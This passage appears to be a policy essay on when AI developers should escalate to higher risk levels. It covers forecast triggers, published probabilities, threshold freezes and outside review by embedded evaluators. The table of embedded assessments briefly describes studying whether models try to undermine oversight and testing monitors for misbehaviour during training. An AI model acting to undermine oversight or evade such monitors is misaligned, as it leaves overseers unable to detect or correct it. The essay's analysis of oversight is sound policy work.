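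The expiry date matters when one argument covers a series of models. Suppose a developer rules out a threshold because it estimates a 2% probability that its model has crossed it, and relies on the same argument for its next few releases. If the odds that the newest model has crossed the threshold double every two months, the probability reaches 14% after six months. Better tools can make such a conclusion outdated even without a new model. For example, a different scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on one task.

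The main drawback is that false alarms can last for years, because the laboratory evidence a developer needs to return to the lower level is slow to produce and may never arrive. Frequent expiry would also leave experts less time to do each assessment well, the problem that once led Anthropic to lengthen its testing interval.

### Acting on a forecast

Even a developer that escalates as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold may have no safeguards ready. Under a forecast trigger, the developer starts preparing them earlier, when it expects a coming model to reach the threshold.

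Anthropic's early policy did this with a sixfold margin of computing power, which the company later dropped. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example of a normal pace, that margin would last nearly ten months. At double that pace, an 81-fold yearly gain, it would last less than five. A fixed margin therefore gives less warning when progress is faster, which is when a developer needs more time. To avoid this, the developer would have to widen the margin as progress speeds up.

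The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers. Following the Code, METR's example framework includes such estimates and always defines at least one tier beyond what the developer's models can do now. Publishing the estimates would let outsiders check whether the dates keep moving earlier, but signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

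A forecast trigger would also make developers act on warnings they already give. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus stated that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Under a forecast trigger, the warning in the prospectus would require Anthropic to start work without waiting for a finding that it had crossed the threshold.

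Forecasts about future models are often wrong, so this rule would produce more false alarms than a reversed default. The false alarms would be less burdensome, though, if the developer only had to build and test safeguards at that point, as Anthropic did after Sonnet 3.7, without yet imposing them on customers.

### One model history under three rules

An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of the rules. A developer releases a new model every three months, and each one replaces the last. The chance that a model has crossed a threshold is 1% for model A, released in month 0, then 3% for B, 8% for C, 20% for D, 40% for E and 65% for F, released in month 15. The developer always forecasts the next model's figure correctly. Building the safeguards for the higher level takes three months, and the developer keeps selling its newest model during that time.

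A reluctant developer might apply the present rule by starting work once the newest model has more likely than not crossed the threshold. Under a reversed default with a 5% limit, work starts when there is at least a 5% chance that the newest model has crossed it. Under a forecast trigger with the same limit, work starts when there is at least a 5% chance that the next model will cross it. The averages in the table run to month 18.

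| Rule | Work starts | Safeguards ready | Months gained | Average months of a dangerous model without safeguards | Average months of needless safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for "more likely than not" | Month 15 | Month 18 | none | 4.1 | 0 |
| Reversed default | Month 6 | Month 9 | 9 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Forecast trigger | Month 3 | Month 6 | 12 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

Suppose E turns out to have been the first model to cross the threshold. Under the present rule, customers use dangerous models without the safeguards for six months. Under either of the other rules, this never happens. The reversed default produces one false alarm, for D, and the forecast trigger produces two, for C and D. If progress stalls and even F is safe, the false alarms rise to three under the reversed default and four under the forecast trigger.

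The reversed default is better than waiting if a month of exposure is at least 1.4 times as bad as a month of needless safeguards, a condition easily met for a danger such as a biological weapon. Going further and adopting a forecast trigger is worthwhile only if exposure is at least 11.5 times as bad. Most of the benefit in this example comes from no longer waiting until a crossing is likely. Forecasting adds a smaller improvement and requires more needless safeguards for each month of exposure it prevents.

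### Publishing probabilities and scoring them

Words such as "low" and "not yet" can hide how close a result is to the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR later estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase. If the true figure is as likely to be above that estimate as below it, there is about a 50% chance that it exceeds two. A company could describe this evidence as "not yet" or as "about 50%", but if it escalates at 5%, only the second description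 would tell a reader that it should act.

For each threshold, a developer would publish a probability before release and leave it on record. Once the answer was known, anyone could score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), with lower scores being better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. A long series of forecasts is more informative than any single score. If a developer gave 5% to each of 20 unrelated claims, and 5% was the right probability for each, the chance of four or more coming true would be under 2%.

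It never becomes clear whether models have crossed most thresholds, so developers should also forecast results that can be clearly checked. For example, Google could state the chance that Gemini 3.7 Flash will solve at least five of its 13 harder hacking challenges when testers try the model again in a year with better tools.

Publishing a probability doesn't itself cause false alarms, but if a rule attaches duties to a 5% figure, a developer may find reasons to write 4%. It may also worry that a lawyer will quote the number after an accident. Collman and colleagues answer the objection that such estimates are falsely precise by pointing to NASA, which often publishes its estimated probability of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. AI developers' estimates would be rougher because they can't test a catastrophe repeatedly, as NASA can test parts before a launch. They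 could therefore publish a range.

### Smaller steps, with an outlook

A developer has a strong reason to avoid concluding that a model has reached a higher risk level if that conclusion brings all the level's burdens at once. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research, each with a milder version of the safeguards.

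Under the escalation formula, adding safeguards in steps helps even a developer with no wish to delay. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so that adding all the safeguards at once is worthwhile when the probability that they are needed reaches 4.8%. Suppose also that the least burdensome measures, such as logging and account checks, make up a quarter of the total burden and prevent half of the harm. Those are worth adding at 2.4%, and the rest at 7%. If the odds double every two months, the first measures arrive two months earlier than they would in a single step, and the rest a little over a month later. Adding safeguards in steps also reduces the burden of false alarms.

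Google's tracked levels and alerts partly achieve this. But some safeguards are hard to introduce in stages. A company with only half the security it needs can still have its model weights stolen, so protection against theft may have to be introduced all at once.

A developer could publish an outlook beside its risk level, as credit agencies do with their ratings, to warn of a higher level without yet taking on that level's obligations. It could write "High, likely to reach Critical within six months" and list what it would have to build. Customers would keep a stable rating, and governments would get notice. If the outlook were wrong, the harm would mostly be unneeded preparation and some embarrassment. But developers could also use outlooks to delay upgrades, so a developer that has neither raised the level nor withdrawn the outlook by the end of the stated period should have to explain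 why in public.

### Freezing the threshold

Some developers have changed a threshold after seeing results that might have met it. Anthropic's policy makes this easy, since the board can approve a revision that takes effect the day the company publishes it.

A freeze on threshold definitions would start with an event that the developer can't easily postpone, such as the first test result above an alert threshold. After that, the developer could still publish a new definition but would also have to report its finding for that model under the old one. Anthropic might then have reported that Mythos Preview had crossed the old novel-weapons threshold on a literal reading but not the new one, and explained why it preferred the new one. Readers could have judged the revision and the model separately.

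OpenAI came close to this with Astra when it announced a rewrite and then applied the existing text, though it did so by choice.

A freeze keeps bad thresholds in force for longer. A strict freeze on the old wording about novel weapons would have produced a series of false alarms. Reporting under both the old and new texts limits the damage, provided that safeguards follow the old text only until an outside reviewer agrees that it was mistaken. Developers might also respond to a freeze by writing vaguer thresholds, which would make it worthless.

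### Checking the reassuring answers too

When Anthropic surveyed staff about Opus 4.6, it followed up only on the worrying answers and offered no option lower than "<50%". METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how much access each respondent had to the model and for how long.

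The company could take METR's advice further by having an interviewer who doesn't know how people answered speak to everyone, or to equal random samples of worried and reassured respondents. It could likewise investigate a sample of its own research projects in which nobody reported a contribution from AI, along with the reported successes. Before retiring a test that its models had started to pass, it would have to name a harder one.

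Surveying more staff reduces only sampling error. If nobody in a random sample of 60 thinks a model can replace a junior researcher, probably fewer than one in twenty of the whole staff think so. With a sample of 16, the same result would only support an upper limit of about one in six. But if everyone misjudges the model in the same direction, a larger sample won't correct the error. METR also suggested tracking the efficiency of training methods and spending on research, which may show a change earlier.

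This remedy causes the fewest false alarms because it corrects overestimates of risk as well as underestimates. It mostly takes staff time, and it causes some discomfort for managers who would rather not reopen a favorable answer.

### Letting outsiders check the rating

Under the other rules, the developer still judges its own product. Outside review could correct that if reviewers see enough information and report early enough to affect the developer's decision.

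METR's work on Anthropic shows what outside reviewers can add. They saw the private Risk Report and much other internal data, and reached a less reassuring conclusion about the research threshold than the public version had. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, particularly for research on how to speed up AI, but readers have to trust METR's argument because they can't check it. The November review also appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it covered.

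Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. This is circular, because a finding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold most needs checking but doesn't trigger the requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for a review, and Anthropic has invited METR voluntarily. A better rule would make review automatic whenever the developer reports that it can't confidently rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

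OpenAI has tried embedding independent evaluators in the company. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Group | Work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
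| Goodfire | Examining models' internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitors planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's limits. Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although risk ratings can remain overdue longest for those models because no release forces a decision. However, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and the Safety and Security Committee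 of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff, who could tell them what they are missing. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this work and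 that it expects to deepen the relationships.

None of the four groups is responsible for checking whether OpenAI chose the right risk level. Their work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards could reveal that a rating is too low, but it isn't designed for that purpose. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising alarms. A short pilot would miss most changes of rating. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after doubting that it was below Critical.

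Publication terms can add further delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix problems before findings come out. That delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. A finding that a risk level is too low is much less useful to attackers, so it could be published sooner.

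Outsiders may also be overcautious, since they lose nothing when a product is delayed but may damage their reputation if they miss a danger. Letting any one reviewer raise the risk level would therefore add false alarms. As a compromise, a reviewer's doubt could trigger temporary safeguards and a deadline for the developer to respond.

### What the law adds

Existing laws mostly hold developers to rules they wrote themselves. According to SaferAI's study, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation is still unclear. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at the revenue Mowshowitz reports, so the fine matters mainly as an official finding of wrongdoing.

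New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which sets criteria for the frameworks they submit. EU penalties are large enough to affect a launch decision. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

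Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework would approve a late rating if the framework allowed one. Yearly audits are also slow for a field in which OpenAI's cyber rating went from below High to Critical in less than ten months.

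Three proposals before the US Congress would give the government part of the decision. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up evaluations and a regulator able to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government involvement would directly address the developer's conflict of interest, and a rule for every American developer would also weaken the argument that a careful company only hands the lead to a careless one. But a regulator with too few experts could cause new delays, especially if developers waited for its decision before acting on their own doubts.

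### The case against early triggers

A developer that correctly escalates at a 4.8% probability of danger may be wrong about 20 times for every time it is right. After that many false alarms, engineers may look for exceptions and officials may ignore the notices. If this halved the safeguards' effectiveness, the escalation formula would raise the right trigger from 4.8% to 9.1%. Some alarm fatigue therefore justifies a somewhat later trigger, but not waiting for near certainty. Publishing the probability would also help, because people who know the danger was put at 5% should not be surprised when it turns out not to be real.

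Lost benefits could justify waiting longer to escalate. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them, and some of the organisations that OpenAI shut out of Astra's strongest tools could have used those tools for such repairs. If these losses made a false alarm three times as harmful, the escalation point would rise from 4.8% to 13%. The adjustment would be smaller for weapons knowledge, which has fewer good uses, though Anthropic's classifiers have blocked some legitimate help for biologists. A single trigger for every danger would therefore be too early for some and too late for others. In both fields, giving trusted users access while keeping the safeguards on for everyone else reduces the loss.

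The objection that developers would stop testing is harder to answer. A reversed default removes the temptation to skip an awkward test or run it with weak tools, because a developer with no results stays at the higher level. But once a developer has the higher level's safeguards in place, it has less reason to test for that threshold again, as Anthropic has acknowledged. A model could then cross the next threshold unnoticed. The reversed default would have to apply to that threshold too, so that a developer that stopped testing would also have to adopt the next level's safeguards.
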